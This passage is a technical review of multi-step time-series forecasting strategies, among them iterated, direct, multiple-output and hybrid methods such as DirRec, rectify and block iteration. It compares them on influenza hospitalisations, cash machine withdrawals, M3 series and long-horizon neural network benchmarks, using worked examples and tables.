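Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 600 are susceptible and 60 are infected, with β = 1.6 and γ = 0.8. The first week brings 1.6 × 600 × 60 / 1,000 = 57.6 new infections. That leaves 542.4 people susceptible and 69.6 infected, which are the inputs for the next week. The table compares the resulting forecast with one that uses a β 10% too high.

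| Week | New infections, β = 1.6 | New infections, β = 1.76 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.6 | 63.4 | +10% |
| 2 | 60.4 | 71.2 | +18% |
| 3 | 57.3 | 70.7 | +23% |
| 4 | 49.0 | 61.1 | +25% |
| 6 | 27.5 | 31.3 | +14% |
| 8 | 12.2 | 11.8 | −3% |

The error builds up for four weeks and then shrinks, because a larger epidemic runs out of susceptible people sooner. The forecast peak is 18% too high but comes in the right week. The model can also predict a peak while infections are still rising, even if the earlier data contain no peak. An autoregression can do this only if it is fitted to past epidemics that show when growth tends to stop.

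Models of this kind are common in the hubs. Wang and colleagues count seven among the 17 models that forecast hospital admissions for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. These models usually add detail to the basic equations, as GLEAM does by simulating travel between places. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* lists a GLEAM model among FluSight's top five in both 2022–23 and 2023–24.

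### Other recent entries

Results from later seasons do not establish one best strategy either. In the first five weeks of the 2024–25 season, an iterated model from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory did better than both the baseline and Carnegie Mellon University's entry, which has often been among the best. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* describes the model's method, dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a linear rule for moving from one step to the next and applies it repeatedly.

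The Carnegie Mellon entry included autoregressions on hospital admissions and emergency department visits. Delphi's *season summary 2025 presentation* (2025) gives a rough formula that uses the values of both predictors from one and two weeks before the target. The formula could be used for direct or iterated forecasts, but iterating it would also require forecasts of emergency department visits.

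InfluPaint was among the top models in 2024–25. It fills in the missing weeks of a season much as image software fills in the missing part of a picture, so it produces the future weeks together, like a multiple-output model. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, an early version ranked ninth of 17 in 2022–23 and left a mismatch where the observed weeks met the generated ones. Google's first global flood model had a similar problem at the start of its forecasts.

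Iterated models were still in use in early 2026. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists among its contributors a Northeastern University team that uses a branching process. This method simulates how each group of infected people infects the next, so it also moves forward one step at a time.

Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) find in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models when the target was influenza-like illness, but not consistently after it changed to hospital admissions. FluSight's combined forecast was among the best every year. The types of model differ in much more than whether they forecast iteratively or directly, so these results don't show which strategy is better, but they give little reason to rule out either.

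The best method may also change during an outbreak. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *IDOBE*, tested 11 models' forecasts one to four weeks ahead on more than 10,000 outbreaks of 13 diseases. Simple feedforward networks were the most reliable overall, but the statistical methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, were slightly better before the peak. Both statistical methods build forecasts for later weeks from a one-step model.

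### Revised data

Some hospitals report late, so the latest admissions figure can change after a forecast goes out. Suppose admissions were 80 last week and 100 this week, but the first report for this week shows only 90. Suppose also that a one-step model predicts each weekly change to be 80% of the previous one. From the correct figures, it forecasts 116, 129, 139 and 147 for the next four weeks. From the first report, it forecasts 98, 104, 110 and 114. The missing 10 admissions lower both the starting level and the apparent growth, so by the fourth week the forecast is more than 30 below the one made from the correct figures.

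A direct regression with equivalent weights would make the same error. But the forecaster can train it on first-reported figures, with the final figures as its target, so that the weight on the latest report reflects how well such reports predict the final figures. This is harder with an iterated model, because its later inputs mix first reports with forecasts of final figures. The forecaster can instead estimate the final value of the latest report and iterate from that estimate. Either remedy requires a record of past first reports, which a new reporting system does not have.

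Ray and colleagues took simpler precautions against data revisions. For their first forecast of 2023–24, when the latest figures were still tentative, they combined forecasts that used the last observation with forecasts that left it out. They used the two older data sources only for past seasons, partly to avoid their revisions. Flusion still ranked first when they scored only the forecasts whose latest figure later changed by fewer than 10 admissions. Jafari and colleagues dealt with revisions in their test by using each series as it stood on the forecast date.

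### Coherent paths

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for forecasts of daily hospital admissions up to 28 days ahead, which makes jumps between one day's forecast and the next easy to see. Wang and colleagues trained multiple-output networks to forecast blocks of 7, 14 or 28 days. They expected the short blocks to be more accurate but to leave jumps where one block meets the next, such as between days 7 and 8. Using a 28-day block avoids these jumps, but the network has to fit more days at once. Their final forecast for each day is the median of forecasts from 15 networks: four with 7-day blocks, seven with 14-day blocks and four with 28-day blocks.

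During the Omicron wave of 2021–22, this forecast had a lower average error than the hub's combined forecast, by 27 admissions per state at 7 days and 69 at 28 days. The comparison probably favours the new model, because Wang and colleagues trained and scored it on seven-day averages, while the hub's teams forecast daily counts. It also does not show how much the mixture of block lengths contributed to the lower error.

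A smooth central forecast does not show how the uncertainty in one week relates to the uncertainty in the next. FluSight scores the quantiles for each week separately, so a direct model can score well without this information. But some decisions depend on several weeks together. Suppose each of the next four weeks has a 20% chance of exceeding a hospital's capacity. The chance of exceeding it in at least one week is 20% if all four weeks always exceed it together, but 59% if the weeks are independent. The weekly forecasts are identical in both cases. A forecaster can estimate this chance by simulating paths with an iterated model, or a generative model such as InfluPaint, and counting the share that exceed capacity at least once. The paths also give a range of dates for the peak.

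## Cash machine withdrawals, 56 days ahead, and hybrid strategies

Banks use forecasts of cash withdrawals to decide how much money to load into each machine. In the NN5 forecasting competition, entrants received about two years of daily withdrawals from 111 cash machines in the UK and had to forecast the next 56 days. That is twice as many steps as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for. Ben Taieb and colleagues used these series to compare iterated, direct and multiple-output forecasts with two hybrids, DirRec and DIRMO.

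Withdrawals follow a strong weekly pattern and a weaker monthly one. Ben Taieb and colleagues tested the strategies with and without first removing these patterns, and with and without a search for the most useful lags. Their score is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE), which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 80 has an error of 22% and a forecast of 120 has an error of 18%. The published scores are averages over all 56 days, so they do not show whether the ranking of the strategies changes between the first day and the last.

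Every strategy used the same learning method, nearest neighbours. The method forecasts by finding the stretches of a machine's record most similar to the latest one and averaging what came next. It compared 24 lags on average. The main setting is the number of stretches, or neighbours, to average.

### DirRec and DIRMO

*Time Series Prediction using DirRec Strategy* (Sorjamaa and Lendasse, 2006) proposed a hybrid that fits a separate model for each step, as direct forecasting does, but also gives each model the forecasts for the earlier steps. The first model forecasts tomorrow from the observed lags, and the second forecasts the day after from the same lags plus the first model's forecast. With 24 lags, the model for day 56 has 79 inputs, 55 of which are forecasts.

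Published descriptions differ on how to train these models. In Ben Taieb and colleagues' formula, the third model learns from the values observed on the two days in between and receives forecasts only when predicting. That makes it a one-step model with two extra lags. In *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016) instead train it on the earlier models' forecasts, as Chang and colleagues apparently did with their serial flood networks.

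DIRMO splits the horizon into blocks of s days and fits a separate multiple-output model to each block. With s = 7, eight models each forecast one week. With s = 1 the method is direct forecasting, and with s = 56 it is a single multiple-output forecast. The forecaster can choose one block size based on past accuracy or average the forecasts from several sizes, as Wang and colleagues did for hospital admissions.

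### The NN5 results

The table gives the average SMAPE on the competition's final 56 days. The nearest-neighbour forecasts are averages over different numbers of neighbours. The DIRMO row uses a weighted average over block sizes, which took too long to compute when combined with input selection.

| Strategy | Raw data | Raw data, inputs selected | Seasonality removed | Seasonality removed, inputs selected |
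|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-output | 21.55 | 21.78 | 20.27 | 20.28 |
| DIRMO | 21.70 | – | 20.15 | – |
| Iterated | 23.71 | 22.45 | 21.39 | 21.39 |
| Direct | 23.06 | 23.14 | 21.65 | 21.54 |
| DirRec | 40.37 | 39.88 | 21.58 | 21.48 |

Multiple-output forecasts have 3 to 7% lower error than the better of the iterated and direct forecasts. Dividing the horizon into blocks makes almost no further difference. Removing seasonality lowers the multiple-output error by about 6% and the iterated error by about 10%, so it matters at least as much as the choice of strategy. Selecting inputs has little effect on the error once seasonality is removed.

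Ben Taieb and colleagues conclude that multiple-output strategies are "invariably" the best. On the final 56 days, these strategies had the lowest average errors in all 12 combinations of settings tried. Their advantage was less clear in the earlier test, on the last 56 days of the historical record. With seasonality removed and no input selection, the iterated forecasts scored 19.39 and the multiple-output ones 19.21, which was not a significant difference.

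The usual explanation for the gain is that a multiple-output model preserves the dependence between future days. A more specific explanation for nearest neighbours is that the direct forecast has more choices to make, so chance can affect it more. If every horizon uses the same lags, both forecasts rank similar stretches in the same order and differ only in how many they average. The multiple-output forecast uses one number of neighbours for all 56 days, while the direct forecast picks a number for each day. The results fit this explanation. When Ben Taieb and colleagues used the single best number of neighbours instead of averaging over several, the error on the adjusted data rose to 23.98 for the direct forecast but only to 21.11 for the multiple-output forecast, which doubled the gap.

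DirRec's error of 40% on the raw data is harder to explain. Sorjamaa and Lendasse had also used nearest neighbours, and on their two series, one of them Polish electricity demand, DirRec was more accurate than both iterated and direct forecasts. One possible reason for the large error is that nearest neighbours compares all the inputs at once, so by the later days the search depends more on earlier forecasts than on observed withdrawals. A poor match adds much less error once the weekly pattern has been removed.

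Simple methods did about as well as the best strategy. In the earlier test, the best multiple-output version scored 18.81, compared with 18.94 for a multiple regression and 19.55 for a moving average. The moving average beat the direct nearest-neighbour forecasts in every setting.

### Rectify, worked on three steps

DirRec feeds forecasts into later models. Rectify, which Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2012), in *Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting*, proposed, keeps the iterated forecast and adds a direct forecast of its error. The steps are:

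1. Fit a one-step model and run it forward from every date in the record.
2. Subtract each forecast from the value that followed, which gives a set of past errors for every horizon.
3. For each horizon, fit a second model that predicts this error from the data available on the forecast date.
4. Add the predicted error to the new iterated forecast.

The water tank from the earlier example shows how this works. Its one-lag model has a coefficient of 0.665, so iterating puts weights of 0.665, 0.442 and 0.294 on the latest reading. With plenty of data, regressing the past errors on the reading gives coefficients of 0, 0.190 and 0.306. If the latest reading is 2 above the mean, the forecasts are:

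| Hours ahead | Iterated forecast | Predicted error | Rectified forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.20 |

The correction is zero at one hour because least squares has already removed any linear relationship between the reading and the one-step error. At two and three hours, the iterated forecast returns to the mean too early, and the correction offsets this.

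The rectified forecasts are also identical to the direct forecasts, since the direct weights are 0.665, 0.632 and 0.600. The two always match when both stages are least-squares regressions on the same inputs and dates. Rectify can therefore improve on a direct forecast only if the second model is of a different kind or the forecaster limits the size of the correction.

Adding only part of the estimated correction can help when data are short. At 20 hours with only 100 readings, the tank's iterated forecast had an expected MSFE of 1.00 and the direct forecast about 1.02. If the forecaster adds half the correction, the error from the wrong one-step model falls from 0.063 to 0.016 and the direct regression's estimation error falls from 0.08 to 0.02, each a quarter of its original size. With the unavoidable error of 0.937, the total MSFE is 0.97, lower than with either method alone. In this linear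 case, adding half the correction is the same as taking an equally weighted average of the iterated and direct forecasts.

Rectify normally combines a linear iterated model with a nonlinear correction. Ben Taieb and Hyndman tested it on simulated series and on data from NN5 and the M3 Competition, an earlier contest with 3,003 series. They report that it always did about as well as the better of the iterated and direct strategies, or better. A forecaster who uses it does not have to choose between the two. *Boosting multi-step autoregressive forecasts* describes a later version that uses boosting to build the correction at each horizon.

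### Bias and variance in simulated series

Real series do not show whether a strategy fails because of bias or variance, so Ben Taieb and Atiya simulated one linear and two nonlinear processes. For each process they generated 2,000 training series of 50, 100 or 400 observations, fitted nearest neighbours and small neural networks, and forecast ten or more steps ahead. At each horizon they measured bias as the gap between the average forecast and the true expected value, and variance as the spread of the forecasts around their average.

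The iterated forecasts generally had the highest variance, and for most processes it grew with the horizon. Their bias was sometimes the lowest of any strategy and sometimes among the highest. Compared with the other strategies, they did best on short series. They also did well when a neural network could represent the true process, as it could for the linear process and one of the nonlinear ones.

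The high variance under iteration is the opposite of the result for the correctly specified AR(1). Green and colleagues (2025) express the iterated forecast's estimation variance as the one-step variance multiplied by an amplification factor, which eventually shrinks for the AR(1). Ben Taieb and Atiya show that in nonlinear models, a steep fitted curve magnifies the error in each forecast used as an input.

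Direct forecasts improved relative to the others as the series grew longer. With 400 observations they generally had the smallest bias, but with neural networks their variance remained a problem. Multiple-output forecasts had low variance, especially on short series. Their bias was high at the first few steps because the larger errors at distant horizons dominate training, as in the influenza networks.

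Ben Taieb and Atiya explain the low variance by counting training errors per coefficient. For example, with 50 observations, ten steps, and networks with two inputs and two hidden units, a separate network for step 10 has 39 training errors and nine coefficients, or 4.3 errors per coefficient. A multiple-output network has 390 errors and 36 coefficients, or 10.8 per coefficient. Nearest neighbours has only one setting, the number of neighbours, so the errors per setting rise from 39 to 390. The count exaggerates the benefit, because errors at neighbouring horizons share most of their shocks, but it suggests that nearest neighbours gains more than networks from fitting all horizons together. The large multiple-output advantage in NN5 may therefore be partly due to the learning method.

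The compromise they recommend fits a separate model for each step h but trains it on the errors at steps h − 1, h and h + 1. It kept much of the reduction in variance without the large bias at short horizons. Another variant iterates a one-step model but, for each horizon, chooses the coefficients that minimise the error at that horizon. It had lower variance than ordinary iteration at long horizons, and was never among the best or the worst.

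### Eighteen months ahead on 1,045 series

The multiple-output advantage disappeared in a larger comparison on monthly data. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, forecast 1,045 series from the M3 Competition 18 months ahead. Each series had 81 to 126 months of data, including the 18 they held back for testing. They call the multiple-output strategy "direct" and the direct strategy "multi", so the labels in this table differ from theirs. The scores are average SMAPEs.

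| Method | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, iterated | 9.53 | 12.34 | 15.00 |
| Network, direct | 9.53 | 12.69 | 16.08 |
| Network, multiple-output | 10.72 | 13.55 | 16.20 |
| Bayesian network, iterated | 9.39 | 12.08 | 14.80 |
| Bayesian network, direct | 9.48 | 12.70 | 15.96 |
| Latest value, adjusted for season | 10.78 | 12.46 | 15.08 |
| Theta | 8.96 | 10.53 | 13.19 |

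For both kinds of network, direct forecasts are about as good as iterated ones in the first six months and 7 to 8% worse in the last six. Estimation error would produce this pattern on such short series, and the pattern matches the American economic data at two years. The direct networks also took 14 to 16 times as long to compute as the iterated ones.

The multiple-output network is the worst of the three throughout. Its high error fits Ben Taieb and Atiya's simulations in the first six months but not in the last six, because a multiple-output model should do relatively well on short series and distant horizons. It should also have had an advantage over separate networks by their count of errors per coefficient.

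The choice of preprocessing may have favoured iteration. Makridakis and colleagues picked the adjustments for trend, seasonality and changing variance partly by how well a network then forecast one step ahead, measured on the same 18 months they used for the final scores. An iterated forecast uses that one-step network, while the other two strategies use networks with different targets.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of strategy. Theta, the simple statistical method that did best in the original M3 Competition, was more accurate than every network at every range of horizons. From month 7 onwards, the direct and multiple-output networks were less accurate than repeating the latest seasonally adjusted value.

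### One family of strategies

*Stratify* extends rectify to cover all these strategies. A forecaster chooses a base strategy, then a second strategy to forecast the base's errors. Each can be direct, DirRec or iterated, with blocks of any size that divides the horizon evenly. For example, an iterated strategy with blocks of 40 steps uses one multiple-output model to forecast the first 40 steps, then runs it again on its own forecasts to reach step 80. The original rectify is an iterated base with a direct correction, both in blocks of one step.

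Green and colleagues tested this family on 18 data sets, mostly from traffic, energy and weather, at horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps. They used five kinds of model and three random seeds, for a total of 1,080 experiments. In over 84% of them, the best new combination had a lower mean squared error than the best existing strategy. The median reduction was about 5% for random forests (averages of many decision trees), simple feedforward networks and transformers, and 15 to 20% for two kinds of recurrent network.

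The 84% is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are far more new combinations than old strategies. To save computing time, Green and colleagues tested the full family only with the feedforward network. With the other four models, they tried only iterated strategies in blocks, with corrections of the same type. At a horizon of 10, the four block sizes (1, 2, 5 and 10) give four old strategies and up to 16 new combinations. At a horizon of 80, ten block sizes give ten old strategies and up to 100 new combinations. If all were equally good, a new combination would still have the lowest error about 80% of the time at 10 steps and 91% at 80. For random forests the actual share was 70%, lower than chance alone would give.

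Average ranks across all the tasks are better evidence, because a combination ranks highly only if it does well repeatedly. With the feedforward network, the ten best new combinations ranked significantly above 60% of the existing strategies. No existing strategy was significantly better than another, so the clear ranking in the NN5 data does not seem to hold across these 18 data sets. The three best combinations all used a direct base that forecast the horizon in two halves, with a direct correction in blocks.

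Some of the improvement may come from adding a second model rather than from how the strategies divide the horizon. A second network trained on the first one's errors can correct a poor fit of any kind, and the gains were largest for the recurrent networks. Comparing each combination with a larger single network, or with an average of two networks, would separate these explanations.

### Choosing a strategy in advance

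In his section of the review *Forecasting* (2020), Ben Taieb calls the choice of strategy an empirical question. In practice, the forecaster answers it by validation, holding back the latest part of the record, trying each strategy on it and keeping the one with the lowest error.

Choosing the setting with the lowest error in the earlier test worked well in NN5. That setting, a multiple-output forecast with seasonality removed and inputs selected, scored 20.28 on the final 56 days, slightly worse than the best score of any setting, 20.15. It would have beaten the best neural-network and machine-learning entry in the competition, which scored 20.4. But Ben Taieb and colleagues made one choice for all 111 machines, so chance differences between machines largely averaged out, and the two test periods were consecutive. A bank that chose a separate strategy for each machine from one 56-day period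 would have much less evidence for each choice.

Averaging several candidates is sometimes safer than picking one. On the final NN5 data with seasonality removed, every strategy did better when it averaged over different numbers of neighbours than when it used only the number selected as best. The evidence is mixed for DIRMO's block sizes. On the raw data, a plain average over sizes had an error of 21.73, compared with 22.27 for the selected size. On the seasonally adjusted data, the selected size was slightly better, at 20.18 compared with 20.38.

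Nobody has shown that validation can find the best combination in the larger *Stratify* family. Green and colleagues compare the lowest errors after the fact and leave methods for choosing in advance to future work. At a horizon of 80, the full family has 28 distinct strategies and 784 ways to pair them, so the pair with the lowest validation error may rank first by chance. A fixed default would avoid the search. For the four models with the smaller set of combinations, an iterated base that forecasts the horizon in two halves, followed by a multiple-output correction of the whole horizon, had the best average rank. This combination needs only two trained models, but it has not been tested on data that played no part in its selection.

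## Neural networks with horizons of hundreds of steps

The longest horizon in the *Stratify* experiments was 80 steps. Research on neural networks often goes much further, and most papers ask for the next 96, 192, 336 and 720 values of the same few public data sets. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Architecture*, describe the main ones:

| Data set | Contents | Interval | Length of 720 steps |
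|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 7 readings from electricity transformers, such as load and oil temperature | 1 hour | 30 days |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same 7 readings | 15 minutes | 7.5 days |
| Electricity | Consumption of 321 customers | 1 hour | 30 days |
| Traffic | 862 road sensors around San Francisco | 1 hour | 30 days |
| Weather | 21 measurements | 10 minutes | 5 days |

The usual score is the MSE, averaged over steps 1 to H, on data rescaled so that each series has a variance of 1 over the training period. Because the thousands of forecasts in a test overlap, they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. ETTh1, for example, has 17,420 hourly readings, and the last fifth, which most papers use for testing, covers fewer than five separate 30-day periods.

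### The move away from iteration

Earlier neural forecasters, such as DeepAR, predicted one value at a time and fed each prediction back in as input. *To See Far, Look Close* (Ma, Mu and colleagues, 2026) traces the move away from this method to Informer, a 2021 network that predicted the whole horizon in a single pass. Informer is a transformer, a kind of network that compares every part of its input with every other part. For a horizon of 720 steps, it needed one pass instead of 720 and did not use its own predictions as input. This is a multiple-output forecast, though these papers also call it "direct".

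Many more transformers followed, each with lower reported errors than the last. Then Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, found that one-layer linear models had lower errors than the existing transformers on all nine data sets they tried, often by a large margin. Their best-known model, DLinear, splits the input into a moving average and a remainder and multiplies each by a set of weights. Every future step has its own weights, so DLinear is close to running a separate direct regression for each step.

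The earlier papers compared their transformers mainly with iterated models, so some of the improvement credited to the transformer design may have come from forecasting the whole horizon at once. The linear models' results show that the complicated design was unnecessary on these data. They do not show how much forecasting the whole horizon at once improved accuracy, because the linear models and the transformers both did so.

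Shen and colleagues measured this by running the same transformer both ways. The iterated version produced 16 steps at a time, so it needed 45 passes to reach step 720. The table gives the MSEs of one of their two designs, averaged over the four horizons. It leaves out Traffic because the published iterated scores for that data set appear to be copied from those for another.

| Data set | Multiple-output | Iterated | Iterated / multiple-output |
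|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.552 | 1.233 | 2.2 |
| ETTh2 | 0.441 | 0.622 | 1.4 |
| ETTm1 | 0.401 | 1.352 | 3.4 |
| ETTm2 | 0.324 | 0.598 | 1.8 |
| Weather | 0.245 | 0.543 | 2.2 |
| Electricity | 0.159 | 0.465 | 2.9 |

Changing the output made a much larger difference than the choice of transformer. When Shen and colleagues compared six multiple-output designs on these data sets, the worst design's error was at most 35% higher than the best design's.

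Still, the iterated errors are too large to be a necessary result of iteration. An MSE of 1.352 is higher than the variance of the training data, so a constant forecast might have done better. A stable linear model's iterated forecasts would settle at the mean. These transformers were trained only on real past values, and their forecasts apparently drifted once their own output became the input. Shen and colleagues give two causes, this mismatch and the accumulation of errors. The experiment is strong evidence against iterating an ordinarily trained transformer 45 times, but weaker evidence about iterating a few times in longer blocks.

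### Iterating in blocks

The *Stratify* tests included iteration in blocks, where a network forecasts L steps, appends them to its input and runs again, for H/L passes in all. With L = 1 this is ordinary iteration, and with L = H it is a multiple-output forecast. Unlike DIRMO, block iteration uses the same model for every block.

The water tank shows why the best block may be neither very short nor very long. Suppose that the forecaster uses only the latest reading and wants the value 20 hours ahead. For the last hour of a block, the model puts a weight of 0.7 × 0.95^L on the reading. The next block starts from that forecast, so the final weight is

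0.7^(H/L) × 0.95^H

The correct weight contains the factor 0.7 only once, to allow for the error in the thermometer reading. Iteration applies it again at every pass, although the forecasts contain no new thermometer error. Longer blocks reduce this mistake, but they require a weight for a more distant hour, which the forecaster estimates less precisely. The table shows how much the two problems together add to the lowest possible MSFE of 0.937, using the same approximations as before.

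| Block length | Passes | Final weight | 100 readings | 200 readings | 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.086 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.176 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.251 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.008 |

The best of these block lengths increases with the amount of data, from 5 hours with 100 readings to 10 with 200 and 20 with 1,000. More data likewise improves direct forecasts relative to iterated ones.

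Adding distant steps to a block can make a network's forecasts of the near steps worse, as it did for the influenza networks. Input length also matters, because it determines how many observed values remain in the input on later passes. With an input of 720 values and blocks of 96, a 720-step forecast takes eight passes, and the input to the last pass still includes 48 observed values. With an input of 96, the second pass uses only forecasts.

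### Tests of block length

Ma and colleagues tested eight networks on six data sets, with four input lengths and every combination of four block lengths and four horizons. They trained each network only on its first block and iterated it only when forecasting. These are the MSEs of PatchTST, a transformer that groups neighbouring values into patches, with an input of 720 steps:

| Block length | ETTh1, H = 96 | ETTh1, H = 336 | ETTh1, H = 720 | Weather, H = 96 | Weather, H = 336 | Weather, H = 720 |
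|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.405 | 0.450 | 0.455 | 0.150 | 0.255 | 0.345 |
| 192 | 0.418 | 0.469 | 0.473 | 0.159 | 0.257 | 0.331 |
| 336 | 0.437 | 0.503 | 0.514 | 0.166 | 0.266 | 0.334 |
| 720 | 0.479 | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.340 |

When a block is longer than the horizon, the score covers only its first H steps. On ETTh1, the shortest blocks are best at every horizon, and at 720 hours their error is 13% lower than the multiple-output forecast's. Errors do not seem to build up from pass to pass. The averages imply an MSE of about 0.47 over hours 97 to 336 and 0.46 over hours 337 to 720, although the two figures come from slightly different forecast dates.

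On the Weather dataset, blocks of 96 steps are best up to H = 336 but worst at H = 720, where blocks of 192 are best. Ma and colleagues suggest that the shortest blocks cover too little of the periodic pattern. This is plausible, since 96 ten-minute steps cover only 16 hours, less than one daily cycle.

The other networks show a similar contrast. On ETTh1, replacing a single 720-step block with blocks of 96 steps lowers the 720-step error of all eight by 1% to 14%. On Weather, the same change raises the error of PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer, SparseTSF, TimeEmb and DLinear by up to 9%, so the shortest block is not always best.

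Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that iterating in blocks is generally better than forecasting the whole horizon at once (L = H). They point out that L = H gave the best result in only 23% of cases on ETTh1 and 30% on Weather. But they compared four settings, so each would come first about 25% of the time if all four were equally good.

They also picked one input length and one block length for each network and compared that single model with networks trained separately for each horizon. With the same input length, the single model won over 80% of the comparisons on every data set. However, they chose it using the same scores they used for the comparison, and they counted ties as wins. At the horizon equal to its block length, the single model is identical to the separately trained network, so it automatically wins a quarter of the comparisons. An 80% win rate therefore means winning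 about 73% of the remaining comparisons, which is still a good result for a model that needs training only once. The single model also won most comparisons when the separate networks could use the best input length for each horizon.

### Whether distant steps spoil the near ones

To explain why long blocks do badly, Ma and colleagues examined the gradients, which are the directions in which training adjusts a network's weights. They split a 720-step block into four segments and computed a gradient for each. These gradients had little in common and sometimes conflicted. The most distant segment's gradient was the most similar to the overall gradient, which the researchers take as a sign that distant steps dominate training.

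The way they divided the block accounts for much of that last result. Their segments contain 96, 96, 144 and 384 steps, so the last segment makes up over half of the block. If the four gradients were at right angles and their lengths were proportional to the number of steps in each segment, their cosine similarities with the total would be 0.22, 0.22, 0.33 and 0.89. Distant steps dominate an average over 720 steps partly because there are so many of them. A forecaster could give the early steps more weight in training without changing the block length.

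DLinear is a useful check because its future steps share no weights, so fitting later steps cannot take capacity from earlier ones. Yet its error over the first 96 hours of ETTh1 ranged from 0.369 to 0.411 across the four block lengths, so other details of training, such as when it stops, can apparently produce a spread of 11%. This is only a rough guide, because some of DLinear's other ETTh1 scores repeat across horizons and may contain copying errors.

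Shen and colleagues found a much smaller loss of accuracy from long blocks. They trained their best transformer once, for 720 steps, and truncated its forecasts for the shorter horizons. Compared with training a separate network for each horizon, this raised the average MSE by about 2% on ETTh1 and Weather and 7% on ETTh2. By contrast, PatchTST trained for 720 steps on ETTh1 was 18% worse over the first 96 hours than PatchTST trained for 96. The loss of accuracy at the near steps seems to depend heavily on the network and its training.

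Ma and colleagues also extended the horizon until the validation data had room for only one forecast. On ETTh1, iterating blocks of every length was more accurate than using networks trained for the full horizon, and the gap grew as the horizon lengthened. On Weather, blocks of 96 steps eventually became less accurate than those networks, while somewhat longer blocks remained more accurate. These results show that iteration can remain stable for thousands of steps, but a single forecast at the longest horizon can't show which method would usually be more accurate there.

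### Correcting block forecasts

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting*, found a more even result with blocks of 96 steps. Block iteration matched or beat multiple-output forecasting in 7 of 12 comparisons, with its best results on ETTh1. Nguyen and colleagues overstate this in their appendix, where they write that iteration "consistently outperforms" the alternative.

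They also report that feeding forecasts back raised the error of one network by up to 28.8% compared with feeding in the true values. Part of that increase reflects the greater difficulty of a longer horizon, because a network that receives the true values before each block never forecasts more than 96 steps ahead. The 28.8% therefore doesn't measure how much error iteration adds compared with a multiple-output forecast.

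To reduce the errors, Nguyen and colleagues add a second, small network, much as rectify adds a second model. It learns from the first network's mistakes on data held back from training, and corrects the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. They then apply only part of the correction, often between 10% and 50%. With a transformer called TimeXer on ETTm1, the results were:

| Horizon | Passes | MSE without correction | MSE with correction | Reduction |
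|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1 | 0.322 | 0.313 | 3% |
| 192 | 2 | 0.385 | 0.367 | 5% |
| 336 | 4 | 0.449 | 0.421 | 6% |
| 720 | 8 | 0.563 | 0.524 | 7% |

The gain grows with the number of passes, as expected if the second network reduces errors from iteration. But it is already 3% at 96 steps, where there is no iteration, so some of it comes from having another model and more data. Input length also matters. These networks used only the latest 96 values. When Nguyen and colleagues gave another network, TimeBridge, longer inputs suited to each data set, the correction changed its average MSE by less than 2% on each of the seven data sets.

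### The horizon as an input

Choosing a block length is unnecessary if the network takes the horizon itself as an input. In the continuous-horizon model of Wolff and colleagues, the forecast is

ŷ(t+h) = θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(h) + θ₂φ₂(h) + … + θ₁₆φ₁₆(h)

The network computes the coefficients θ from the history of the series. The curves φ depend only on the horizon, and the network learns them during training. Every forecast is thus a mixture of the same 16 curves plus a constant. To forecast step 40, the network evaluates the curves at 40, without computing the 39 earlier steps.

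A forecaster can also predict steps beyond the training range. In simulations, Wolff and colleagues trained networks on horizons of up to 12 steps and tested them on steps 13 to 24. The continuous version's RMSE was 3 to 6% lower than an iterated network's for all five processes they tried.

The comparison on real data used 16 data sets from forecasting competitions and four kinds of network with matched numbers of parameters. The continuous version had a lower RMSE than the iterated one in 58 of 64 cases, by 19% on average. It beat the multiple-output version in only 40 cases, by 2.6% on average. The largest reductions came at the longest horizon, 48 hours, where they ranged from 5% to 49% depending on the network.

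The limited number of curves could explain this pattern more simply than continuity does. For the competition data, Wolff and colleagues stored the curves as a table with learned values for each step. The model is then a multiple-output network whose forecasts must be mixtures of 17 shapes, which restricts them only if the horizon exceeds 17 steps. With the competitions' usual horizons, only the hourly and monthly series meet that condition. The continuous version won 18 of those 20 cases and 22 of the other 44. Limiting the number of shapes reduces estimation variance, much as a weight curve does in a MIDAS regression.

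Their theoretical result, that a continuous horizon gives a lower variance than a grid of whole steps, needs more caution. They treat the errors at all fractional horizons as extra information, but a monthly series has no observations between months. They tested the model on real series only up to 48 steps ahead, so its usefulness at 720 steps is still unknown.

### Rankings at different horizons

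Even with a fixed output strategy, a forecaster may need several networks if the best one changes with the horizon. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* tests nine multiple-output networks on hourly prices of 12 currencies, cryptocurrencies and share indices, 4 and 24 hours ahead. ModernTCN and PatchTST, the two best networks overall, took the first two places at both horizons on all three assets with detailed results. The order below them changed more. On the Dow Jones index, N-HiTS rose from sixth at 4 hours to third at 24 hours, and iTransformer fell from third to fifth. For the euro against the dollar, no network changed place.

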